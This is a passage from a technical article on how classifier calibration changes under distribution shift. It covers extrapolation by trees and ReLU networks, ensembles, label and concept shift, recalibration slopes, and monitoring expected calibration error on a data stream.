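A decision tree splits the input range at thresholds between training values. Within each resulting interval, called a leaf, it predicts the fraction of training cases that had the outcome. The highest leaf has no upper limit, so if it starts at 0.8, the tree predicts 0.989, the average of c(x) between 0.8 and 1, for every larger x.

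| x | Logistic prediction | Gap | Expected log-loss (nats) | Tree prediction | Gap | Expected log-loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99995 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.989 | 0.49 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.999999998 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.989 | 0.49 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.50 | 20.0 | 0.989 | 0.49 | 2.2 |

Between x = 2 and x = 4, the logistic model's calibration gap stays at almost 0.5, while its expected log-loss doubles. Half the parts are sound, and each of them has a log-loss of ln(1 + exp(5x)), or about 5x nats, so the average is about 2.5x nats. ECE can't exceed 0.5 when the true rate is 0.5, but log-loss has no upper limit. If the readings moved outwards at a constant speed, ECE would jump once and then stay flat while log-loss rose linearly.

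(At x = 8, ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds the prediction to exactly 1, and a program that computes log-loss from it gets infinity for every sound part. If the analyst clips predictions to stay 10⁻¹⁵ away from 0 and 1, no case can cost more than 34.5 nats, and the reported average then partly reflects the choice of clipping value.)

In the earlier example with log-odds of 5x, log-loss eventually fell because cases that contradicted the model's predictions became rare. Here the share of such cases stays fixed. Even if that share were only 1%, expected log-loss would rise by about 0.05 nats per unit of x and reach 2 nats at x = 40, while ECE would stay near 0.01.

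A random forest averages many trees, each fitted to a random resample of the data, so its predictions also level off. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out that a forest's prediction can't leave the range of the training outcomes because it is a weighted average of them. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) notes that the extrapolated value is close to that of the nearest training samples. A forest in *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) predicts the same radius for the planet TOI-163 b at every stellar temperature below 4,500 K. The models in all three papers predict numerical quantities, but the arithmetic is the same when the outcomes are 0 and 1.

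Levelling off is a good guess only if the true relation levels off too. In simulations with inputs far beyond the training range, *Progression* (2024) found that an ordinary forest did worse than all three alternatives, including a forest that extrapolates in a straight line. Forests can also have infinite log-loss at any distance from the data. If every tree puts a part in a leaf that contains only faulty parts, the forest predicts a fault with probability exactly 1, and the loss is infinite if even one such part is sound. Adding one imaginary case of each outcome to every leaf prevents this. A leaf with 20 parts, all faulty, then predicts 21/22, or 0.955, and the loss on a sound part is 3.1 nats.

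### ReLU networks far from the data

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, t), where t is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant called the bias. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive output, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions, with one linear function for each.

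Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident as an input x is multiplied by a growing number α. The network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear, up to a constant, on each. A straight path can't return to a convex region it has left, so it must eventually stay in one region. From then on, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The class with the largest v_k · x therefore outscores every other class by a margin that grows linearly with α. The softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1, then gives that class a probability that approaches 1. With two classes, the network far out along any ray is a logistic regression whose slope depends on the ray's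 direction.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes share the same v_k within a region, which seems a safe assumption for a trained network. A more serious restriction is that the inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, but incomes don't, and entering an income in cents instead of euros multiplies it by 100. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because after the scores are divided by a constant, the network still reaches the same confidence further out.

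Some classifiers have low confidence far from the training data. Hein's group also analyse networks built from radial basis functions, where each class's score is a sum of terms that shrink exponentially with the squared distance to each training case. Far from the training cases, every score is close to zero, so each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, often use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A single GELU unit grows linearly in one direction and flattens to zero in the other, but a network can grow on both sides of its data if it contains units facing in both directions. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. Fourteen contained units facing both ways, and their outputs grew without bound on both sides. One of these 14 returned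 about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the right answer is 40,000. If such an output served as a classifier's log-odds, the classifier's confidence would approach 1 on both sides.

Hein and colleagues also tested the effect on image classifiers. They multiplied images of random noise by α until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and between 8 and 28 for networks trained on three collections of colour photographs. They then developed a training method that penalises confidence on noise. It raised the median α to 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digit network, but the median stayed at 9.9 for one of the photograph networks.

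### Drift towards the training frequencies

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report a seemingly opposite result. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to approach a constant close to the best prediction that ignores the input. For a classifier trained on log-loss, that best prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data.

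Kang's group trained image and text networks on eight datasets and evaluated them on shifted versions, including drawings and sketches of the same objects, skin images from other countries, and photographs with added noise or blur. To measure the size of each shift, they trained a separate simple classifier to tell shifted inputs from training inputs. The more easily it could do this, the closer the networks' predictions were to the constant. The evidence from the Amazon reviews dataset is weaker because, to enlarge the shift, they kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified, and a network is usually less confident about those anyway.

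In Kang and colleagues' explanation, the trained weights of the later layers respond strongly only to the few directions that matter for training inputs. An unfamiliar input produces internal values that lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on a weaker signal. By the last layer the biases dominate the output, and in the trained networks the biases alone gave roughly the training frequencies. They measured both the weakening signal and the output from the biases, and proved a version of the weakening for deep ReLU networks without biases and with inputs of length at most 1.

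This behaviour would be ideal for the factory. Half the training parts were faulty, so a network that returned to 0.5 for broken sensors would be calibrated, with a log-loss of 0.69 nats at any distance from the training data. The loss stays finite even when the outcome rate differs from the training rate. For example, a network that falls back to a training rate of 10% has an expected log-loss of 1.2 nats if the real rate is 50%. But the predictions may stop well short of the training rate, and if accuracy falls faster than confidence as they move towards it, the network is overconfident at intermediate distances.

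Predictions do not always drift towards the constant. When Kang's group altered digits to fool the network, its predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimates age from photographs of faces drifted towards the constant when the group blurred the images, but away from it when they added speckled noise. The group suspects the network treated the speckles as wrinkles. In both exceptions, the internal signal grew instead of shrinking.

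### How both results can hold

Hein's group increase the size of an input without limit, while Kang's mostly change its content and keep its size within a normal range. A ReLU network with no biases except one at the output shows how the two fit together. Multiplying the input by α multiplies every internal value by α, so the log-odds are

b + α × s(x)

where b is the output bias and s(x) is the signal that reaches the last layer. Suppose 10% of training cases had the outcome and b = −2.2, the log-odds of 10%. If an unfamiliar input of normal size gives s = 0.2, the prediction is 12%, close to the training frequency. If the same input is 25 times as large, the log-odds are 2.8 and the prediction is 94%. At 50 times it is 99.96%. A weak signal delays high confidence but doesn't prevent it.

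Hein's own measurements show both effects. The digit network's average confidence was 0.99 on ordinary test digits but only 0.46 on smoothed noise within the normal pixel range. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, average confidence fell only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.83. But when Hein and colleagues clipped the enlarged noise images back to valid pixel values, each of the four networks assigned a confidence above 95% to at least 98.7% of them. Limiting the input range therefore does not guarantee low confidence, because high-contrast noise fits within it.

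Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two results partly by noting that softmax outputs, which are probabilities, can't diverge. However, the log-odds behind them can, and log-loss depends on the log-odds. Their other suggestion, that normalisation layers keep a network's internal values bounded, is more convincing. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the values in a layer and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all of them by 100 doesn't change the result.

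In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error, one layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every training set and every input, whereas without any, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. They also trained small networks on smaller proteins and tested how well they predicted a structural measure for larger ones. Networks with and without layer normalisation did about equally well on small proteins, but on the larger ones the share of variance explained was 0.50 with it and 0.31 without.

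The theorem doesn't cover classifiers trained on log-loss, and its bound grows in proportion to the number of training cases. Bounded log-odds can still be very large. If they level off at 20, log-loss stops growing with distance, but each case the model gets wrong adds 20 nats to the loss. Ziomek and colleagues add that in very high dimensions most pairs of training inputs are nearly at right angles, which makes the training sets that cause explosive growth unlikely. This could be why Kang's group saw similar patterns with and without normalisation.

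There is less evidence on the newest networks for tabular data, such as TabPFN and TabICL, which read a whole training set as part of their input and predict new cases without further fitting. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built an alarm for shifted data on the idea that these models are less confident on such data. They prove that the alarm's signal appears when the shift is severe enough, but none of the ten datasets they checked met the theorem's condition. A more direct test of the mechanism, based on how the training gradients for familiar and shifted cases interfere, gave the expected sign on nine of the ten. This is some indirect evidence for lower confidence at moderate distances, but they also warn that these models can fail silently.

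### Averaging over several models

If many functions fit the training data equally well, a natural response is to fit several and average their probabilities. Suppose two models have log-odds of 10 and −10 at a distant input where the true rate is 0.5. Each has an expected log-loss of 5 nats, while their average prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats. Because −ln is convex, the loss of the average probability is never greater than the average of the models' losses.

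The gain from averaging models depends entirely on how much their predictions disagree. Three logistic regressions for the factory might have slopes of 4, 5 and 6, since they were all fitted to the same readings. The expected log-loss of their average prediction is 4.5 nats at x = 2 and 8.5 at x = 4, hardly better than the 5 and 10 for the model with slope 5 alone. One model that disagreed sharply with the rest would help far more. If nine models out of ten give a fault probability 1 and the tenth gives it probability 0, the average prediction is 0.9 and the expected log-loss is 1.2 nats at any distance from the training data.

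A deep ensemble applies this to neural networks by training the same design several times from different random starting weights. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never compares a new input with the training inputs, so it flags unfamiliar cases only where its members' predictions happen to differ. Rocha and colleagues trained ensembles on a wave pattern and found them confidently wrong at distant points, even where someone with the right formula could have worked out the answer from the training data. Ensembles still do well in many benchmarks, although *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that their apparent advantage narrows once the individual members are calibrated.

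Bayesian averaging is the more principled version. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the network's weights, and updates it with the training data. The analyst then averages the predictions from all possible settings of the weights, in proportion to each setting's updated probability. Where the data don't narrow down the weights, these predictions should conflict, and their average should be less confident.

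*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows how Bayesian model averaging can fail when the inputs change. In its example of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black (value zero) in the training images, so the weights attached to them never affect a training prediction. The data therefore contain no information about these weights, and their posterior distribution is the same as their prior. When noise makes the corners of a new image nonzero, each sampled network multiplies the noise by random weights and passes the result to the next layer. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets these weights to zero, so the network ignores the corners. Bayesian model averaging has the same problem with any linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data.

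Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a compute-intensive sampling method that closely approximates the exact Bayesian average. Their Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a single ordinary network on clean CIFAR-10 images, but on heavily pixelated ones it was only 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. Deep ensembles avoid this problem because every member comes from ordinary training. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) later found the same weakness in another sampler that behaves much like Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

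These are accuracies, and the effect on calibration can differ. Take a model with log-odds 2x₁ + w × x₂, where x₂ was always zero in training, w has a standard normal prior, and x₂ is in fact irrelevant. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, the true probability is 0.88, and a model with w = 0 predicts exactly that. The Bayesian average is only about 0.58. It is underconfident by 0.30 and costs an extra 0.22 nats, which is a large calibration error but a modest log-loss. (In this simple model the more likely outcome stays the same. In a deep network the noise passes through further layers and can change it.)

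One could defend the 0.58, since nobody had evidence that x₂ was irrelevant. I think the prior is more at fault than the averaging.

 

Under that prior, an unused pixel is as likely to matter as any other, so Izmailov's group proposes one that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs didn't vary. The new prior improved accuracy on most corruptions, but the Bayesian network was still less accurate than an ordinarily trained one on photographs with altered contrast.

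The unconstrained weights can also be useful. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) varies the weights only in directions that leave the training predictions unchanged, and reports excellent calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs for large networks. Random responses to a lit corner pixel make a digit harder to read, but they also show that the image is unlike the training images. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, where large ensembles of Bayesian networks did better than ordinary deep ensembles on shifted data but worse on data like the training set.

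*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a prior that depends on the new inputs, so that uncertainty rises with their distance from the training data. Fitting that model requires examples of shifted inputs, which a developer who trains a model once and freezes it doesn't have.

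## Changes in outcome rates and in the relation itself

Inputs often move because something else has changed, and then the movement and the miscalibration have a common cause. In the pneumonia example, the winter outbreak also raises the share of patients who cough, from 10% to 14%. If the model was exactly right for every input before the outbreak, the higher rate of pneumonia caused the miscalibration, and the extra coughs alone could not have. But an analyst who monitors the inputs would notice the extra coughs just as the forecasts for coughing patients became far too low, and might blame the coughs for the error.

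### When the outcome rate changes

By Bayes' rule, the odds of the outcome at input x are the overall odds multiplied by the ratio of two densities: how common x is among cases with the outcome, and how common it is among cases without. Write L(p) for the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) and π for the overall outcome rate. Then

L(c(x)) = L(π) + ln[p(x | 1) / p(x | 0)]

Label shift changes π but not the last term. Subtracting the source equation from the target equation gives

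L(c_T(x)) = L(c_S(x)) + L(π_T) − L(π_S)

so the log-odds of every prediction should move by the same amount. Suppose the rate goes from 3.5% to 14%, as in the Bank Marketing records of telephone sales calls discussed later. The offset is −1.82 + 3.32 = 1.50. A prediction of 0.10 has log-odds of −2.20, which become −0.70, so the corrected prediction is 0.33.

| Old prediction | Corrected prediction | Gap | Excess log-loss without correction (nats) |
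|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.976 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Multiplying each prediction by four, because the rate has quadrupled, would give 0.40 instead of 0.33 in the second row and an impossible 2 in the third. With more than two classes, the analyst multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new rate to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, explains this method.

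If the inputs within each outcome keep their distribution, the correction restores calibration for any model that was calibrated on the source, even if f(x) ≠ c(x). The predictions within each outcome also keep their distribution, so the same derivation works with the prediction s in place of x. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) uses this relation to estimate the target's calibration error before any target outcomes are known.

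Under pure label shift, the error also grows steadily. If the model was calibrated on the source and the rate rises, every forecast is too low, so no errors cancel, and the ECE is simply the new rate minus the mean prediction. This works out as

ECE = |π_T − π_S| × (1 − D)

where D is the mean prediction among cases with the outcome minus the mean prediction among cases without it. D doesn't depend on the rate, so ECE is proportional to the change in the rate. With D = 0.2, going from 3.5% to 14% produces an ECE of 0.084. The calibration part of log-loss grows slowly at first and then faster. It never falls as the rate moves further from its old value, because the target is a mixture of the old population and one in which everybody has the outcome, and the earlier convexity argument applies.

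### When the correction is valid

*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) recommends creating label shift on purpose. In its data, only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly records of country pairs (0.34%) show a pair at war. The paper recommends fitting a logistic regression to all the wars and a small random sample of the other records, then correcting the intercept. If wars make up half the sample, the correction subtracts 5.67 from the intercept, which turns a prediction of 0.5 into 0.0034. The weights on the inputs need no correction if the model has the right form.

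This works because the sampling is random within each outcome. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. The hospital's patients sought care and got the right tests, so they differ from other people with liver cancer. The comparison mixes those differences with signs of the disease. Strictly, the correction requires only that the ratio p(x | 1)/p(x | 0) stay the same at each x. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* calls this weaker condition an invariant density ratio.

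A change in the overall rate does not by itself justify the correction. The bank's model correctly predicts default rates of 2% for salaried applicants and 18% for freelancers. If freelancers go from 50% to 70% of applicants, the overall default rate rises from 10% to 13.2%, but both predictions are still right. Applying the offset for that rise would miscalibrate the model by changing its predictions to 2.7% and 23%.

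The mistake can be much larger if the outcomes haven't arrived yet and the analyst has to estimate the new rate from the inputs. Saerens and colleagues start with the old rate as a first guess, correct the predictions using that guess, take the average of the corrected predictions as the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing. On simulated data with a true rate of 10%, this method estimated 14.7% from the predictions of a network trained on equal classes. Correcting the predictions with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true rate. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that with enough data the method finds the right rate if the model is calibrated on the source and its predictions separate the classes sufficiently.

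Both conditions hold for the bank's model, but label shift itself doesn't. In the old data, 90% of defaulters and 46% of repayers were freelancers. If those percentages still held, a 70% share of freelancers among applicants would imply a default rate of 55%. The method would estimate that rate and correct the predictions to 18% for salaried applicants and 71% for freelancers. Covariate shift, with a default rate of 13.2%, fits the new applications equally well. Garg and colleagues point out that, in general, several assumptions can fit the same unlabelled data and call for different actions.

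### When the relation changes, or seems to

Under concept shift, the relation may change at some inputs and not at others, and in either direction, so no single offset can correct the predictions. A model with f(x) = c(x) on the source can still become miscalibrated, and its ECE can be as large as the average change in c(x) even if the inputs haven't moved. The error needn't grow steadily, since a new rule can change the relation overnight and its repeal can change it back.

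Often, though, the relation appears to change only because an input is missing, as at the bank that records income but not savings. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) describes a model that predicts heart disease from obesity but has no record of smoking. Smokers are less often obese and more often have heart disease, so a model trained on the general population may do badly in a rehabilitation centre full of smokers. The following version of this example uses invented numbers.

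| | Not obese | Obese |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease among non-smokers | 4% | 10% |
| Heart disease among smokers | 20% | 26% |
| Share of smokers, general population | 20% | 10% |
| **Heart disease overall, general population** | **7.2%** | **11.6%** |
| Share of smokers, rehabilitation centre | 90% | 40% |
| **Heart disease overall, rehabilitation centre** | **18.4%** | **16.4%** |

The first two rows give the full relation, which is the same in both places. For a model whose only input is obesity, c(x) more than doubles for people who aren't obese but rises by less than half for those who are. In a logistic regression, the weight on obesity would go from 0.53 to −0.14, and the negative weight would wrongly suggest that obesity protects the heart.

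If the missing variable affects only the outcome and is unrelated to the recorded inputs, c(x) changes but the input distribution does not, as in an example from *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026). Monitoring the inputs would miss this change. If the variable affects only the inputs, the result is ordinary covariate shift. Many variables affect both, and Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that a change in one such variable can alter the inputs, the outcome rate and c(x) at once. In their simulation, the outcome rises with the input within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data shows it falling.

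### Intercept, slope and weights

Once outcomes are available, analysts commonly describe the miscalibration by fitting a logistic regression with the model's own log-odds as its only input:

L(P(outcome = 1)) = a + b × L(f(x))

A calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. Pure label shift moves the intercept by exactly the offset and leaves the slope at 1, so the rise from 3.5% to 14% would give a = 1.50 and b = 1. A study of cardiac arrests in Taiwan, *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City*, found roughly this pattern, with an intercept of 0.71 and a slope of 0.90. (The 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.62 to 1.18, so the predictions may also have been considerably too extreme.)

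A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme: high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The earlier model with log-odds five times too large has a slope of 0.2 and an intercept of 0. The slope alone can't establish calibration, because it stays at 1 when a rate change makes every forecast wrong. In *Validation of clinical prediction models*, Stevens and Poppe (2020) found that 17 of 33 medical papers reported the slope as their only measure of calibration. They would prefer not to call it the "calibration slope", because it measures spread.

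The intercept also needs care because researchers compute it in two ways. Some fit it together with the slope, while others fix the slope at 1 to check whether the predictions are too high or too low on average. Suppose a model's log-odds are twice the true log-odds, and most of its predictions are near 1.8%, where the true probability is 12%. Fitting both gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, but fixing the slope at 1 gives an intercept of about 2.

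Neither number can describe a relation that has changed for some inputs but not others. The slope multiplies all the model's weights by the same factor, whereas a new relation may require each weight to change differently. An analyst can detect this by refitting the weights on new data. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* both recalibrated and refitted a model that predicts success in fertility treatment. Recalibration multiplied every weight by about 0.75. Refitting changed the weight on male infertility from −0.10 to 0.05 but hardly changed the weight on tubal infertility.

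### Why the signs don't identify the cause

In the factory example, the log-odds of a fault are 5x, where x is the sensor reading. If the sensor starts to read 0.3 too low, every prediction's log-odds are 1.5 too low, and the recalibration fit gives an intercept of 1.50 and a slope of 1. The rise in the fault rate from 3.5% to 14% gave the same result, but here the fault rate hasn't changed. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated changes in how an input was measured, keeping the population the same, and found that these changes alone can cause miscalibration.

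A change in the input distribution alone can also shift the intercept. In the earlier example of two groups that both get the prediction 0.3, the intercept, with the slope fixed at 1, rises from 0 to 0.85 if all cases come from the second group.

A slope below 1 may not reflect any change in the world. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, name overfitting as a common cause, and an overfitted model makes predictions that are too extreme from its first day of use. Comparing the slope with its value on source data held back from training would reveal overfitting. The comparison wouldn't rule out noisier measurement, which spreads the predictions out without making them more informative, or a relation in which every input has become less predictive.

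Refitted weights can also change when the relation has not. Suppose the true log-odds are −2 at x = 0 and 0 at both x = 1 and x = 2. A logistic regression fitted to cases at 0 and 1 has a weight of 2, and one fitted to cases at 1 and 2 has a weight of 0. No straight line fits all three points, so the best line depends on where the cases are. Sampling error can also change the weights. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) reports a refitted model for blood clots in which the weight on oral contraceptives went from 0.76 to −7.02, with a standard error of 58.62. Almost nobody in the sample took them.

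Real cases can combine several causes. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that was developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease and tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. Pure label shift would have produced an intercept of about +0.56. The actual intercept was −1.04, with a slope of 0.63, so the model overestimated the risk even though the disease was more common. Label shift alone can't explain that, but the intercept and slope are compatible with any mixture of different patients, different measurements, overfitting and a different relation between the inputs and the disease.

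More data can rule out some explanations. If the factory records which parts were faulty, an analyst can check whether the distribution of readings has changed among faulty parts or among sound ones, as it would if the sensor were off but not under label shift. No such check can distinguish a new relation from a change in an unrecorded input, because both produce the same distribution of recorded inputs and outcomes.

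Knowing how the data arise can help to choose between the remaining explanations. Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that when the mix of patients changes, a model that predicts a disease from its symptoms should keep its discrimination, the ability to rank cases with the outcome above those without, but lose calibration. A model that predicts a future outcome from its causes should keep its calibration but not its discrimination, provided it has learned the true relation. In a collection of published heart-disease models, discrimination varied more for those predicting future outcomes, but only 16 of the 1,170 tests concerned models that predict a disease from symptoms. The argument also assumes that only the causes change in frequency and that no unrecorded variable affects both the predictors and the outcome. If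 an unrecorded variable such as smoking affects both, neither calibration nor discrimination has to stay stable.

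## How to measure calibration error on a moving stream

Expected calibration error (ECE), calibration intercept and calibration slope are computed on a fixed batch of cases. A deployed model makes predictions one after another while the population changes, so the analyst has to choose which cases to put in a batch, and that choice affects whether the error seems to grow.

### Time order and windows

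The analyst should record each prediction before the outcome occurs and keep the cases in the order in which they arrived. A random test set drawn from three years of pooled records is not adequate, because the training data then contain cases from the same months as the test cases. Each prediction should also use only figures that were available when it was made. For example, *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) predicts early repayment of US mortgages from unemployment and mortgage rates that are one month old and house prices that are two months old.

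The next step is to compute the error within windows, such as each month's cases or the latest 1,000. Long windows can hide errors of opposite sign. Suppose a bank predicts a 30% chance of default for every loan in a group, and 35% of the loans from the first half of the year default but only 25% of those from the second. Each half-year has a gap of 0.05, but the year as a whole has none if both halves have the same number of loans.

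If the error grows steadily, a long window also lags behind it. Suppose there are 1,000 cases a month with predictions near 0.5, and the average gap between outcomes and predictions grows by 0.005 a month. A window of W months shows roughly the gap of W/2 months ago, which is too small by 0.0025W. The sampling error is 0.016/√W. Together they give a typical error of 0.016 for a one-month window, 0.012 for three months and 0.030 for twelve. The best length is

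W = (2v/g²)^(1/3)

where g is the monthly growth of the gap and v is the sampling variance for one month. Here it is 2.7 months, but an analyst would need to know g to calculate it, and g is usually the thing to be found out. Some systems therefore adapt the window as outcomes arrive. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes one for clinical models that raises an alarm when calibration error passes a threshold and picks out a recent stable stretch of data for recalibration.

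### The noise floor of ECE

Short windows have a further problem, because ECE is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose such a model makes 1,000 predictions near 0.5, and the analyst sorts them into 10 equal bins. Each bin has 100 cases, so its observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(0.25/100) = 0.05. The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is 0.80 times its standard deviation, or 0.04 here. Absolute values can't cancel, so the ECE is also about 0.04. In general, for n calibrated predictions near p in B equal bins,

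expected ECE ≈ √(2Bp(1 − p)/(πn))

The next table shows what happens if every prediction near 0.5 is too low by the same amount.

| True gap | Expected ECE, 1,000 cases | Expected ECE, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 0.02 | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.100 |

With 1,000 cases per window, a gap that grows at a constant rate therefore seems almost constant at first and then seems to accelerate. From the second row to the last, the true gap becomes five times as large, but the measured ECE becomes only 2.3 times as large.

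ECE can also rise while the model stays calibrated. If the number of cases falls from 4,000 a month to 1,000, the floor doubles from 0.020 to 0.040. If the inputs shift so that a calibrated model's predictions move from near 0.05 to near 0.5, the floor rises from 0.017 to 0.040 with 1,000 cases in each window. Changes in the floor could therefore account for all of a reported increase in ECE under covariate shift. To check, the analyst can simulate outcomes from the model's predictions for each window, compute the ECE, and repeat this many times. For 1,000 predictions near 0.5, most of the simulated values lie between 0.02 and 0.06, so an actual ECE within that range is no evidence of miscalibration.

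Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, ran such a simulation with confidences modelled on those of an image classifier. Across a million samples of 200 cases each, the usual estimate with 15 bins was systematically too high, and they found the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less bias than bins of equal width. Using fewer bins also reduces the bias, but it lets more errors cancel within each bin. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an optimal number of bins that grows with the cube root of the sample size, so doubling the number of bins takes eight times as many cases. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the bias can also differ between models, which makes rankings by ECE unreliable too.

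A newer estimator avoids the floor by fitting a recalibration function on some of the cases and measuring the improvement on the others, so noise in the fitted function can only lower the estimate on average. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *V-ECE* on 176 binary classifiers, with artificial outcomes drawn from known probabilities. Most methods that fit and evaluate on the same cases overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for versions of the new estimator. The new estimator tends to be too low, with a median estimate of 84% of the true error. The median true error was only 0.012, so even a floor of 0.017 would be larger than the error in a typical case.

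### What to report beside ECE

The signed bias, which is the mean outcome minus the mean prediction, has no such floor because random errors cancel in it. For a true gap of 0.02, one window of 1,000 cases gives a signed bias of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.016, which proves little. Averaging twelve windows reduces the standard error to 0.005. Averaging the twelve ECEs only gives a more precise value of 0.043, to compare with a floor of 0.040. (The signed bias misses errors that cancel across predictions, so the calibration slope is useful as well.)

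Log-loss needs no bins and has no floor of this kind either, but it rises when cases become harder to predict. To allow for this, the analyst can subtract the average entropy of the model's predictions. What remains is the average of

(f(x) − y) × ln[f(x)/(1 − f(x))]

which is zero in expectation for a calibrated model and positive for an overconfident one.

A correction can also improve log-loss while making ECE worse. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite and aerial images, temperature scaling was making ECE worse by the fourth of five levels of simulated cloud, but it still improved log-loss at the fifth and heaviest. It also worsened the Brier score, which doesn't use bins, so the choice of bins didn't cause the difference.

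Networks that fit the source data equally well can disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and resampling the cases in a window doesn't measure this variation. A bank that monitors its one deployed model can ignore it, but a claim about how fast a type of model loses calibration requires several training runs.

### Monitoring without too many false alarms

An analyst who tests calibration every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the months are independent. Tests on accumulating data overlap, which reduces the inflation in false alarms but doesn't remove it. In *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), testing ten times at the 5% level gave a false-alarm rate of 21%. Testing at 0.5% each time lowered the rate to 3%, but this requires fixing the number of tests in advance.

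The cumulative-sum chart is an older tool from factory quality control. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, adapt it to calibration. The analyst first chooses an alternative to calibration that would be important to catch, in the form of an intercept and slope on the log-odds scale. For each new case, W is the logarithm of the outcome's probability under that alternative divided by its probability under the model. The chart tracks

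S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W_t)

Suppose the alternative is that the true odds are twice what the model predicts, so a prediction of 0.5 becomes 0.67. If the outcome occurs, the chart rises by ln(0.67/0.5) = 0.29, and otherwise it falls by 0.41. On average it falls by 0.06 per case if the model is right and rises by 0.06 if the alternative is right. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a long period of good calibration from offsetting a later bad one.

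Simulating outcomes from the model's own predictions gives an alarm limit for each step that keeps the chance of a false alarm constant. If that chance is 0.5% per step, the average wait for a false alarm should be 200 steps, and Franck and colleagues found averages between 205 and 234 in simulations. When the true odds were twice the predicted odds, the alarm came after 37 cases on average.

They also trained a network to distinguish vehicles from animals without showing it any planes or birds, and then recalibrated it. The chart raised no alarm during 8,000 images of other objects, then raised one 47 images after planes and birds appeared. This was an easy test, since the new images arrived all at once and the group had used the monitored data for recalibration. Charts set to detect other alternatives, lower odds or a steeper slope, never raised an alarm, so an analyst who doesn't know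 which change to expect should run charts for several alternatives.

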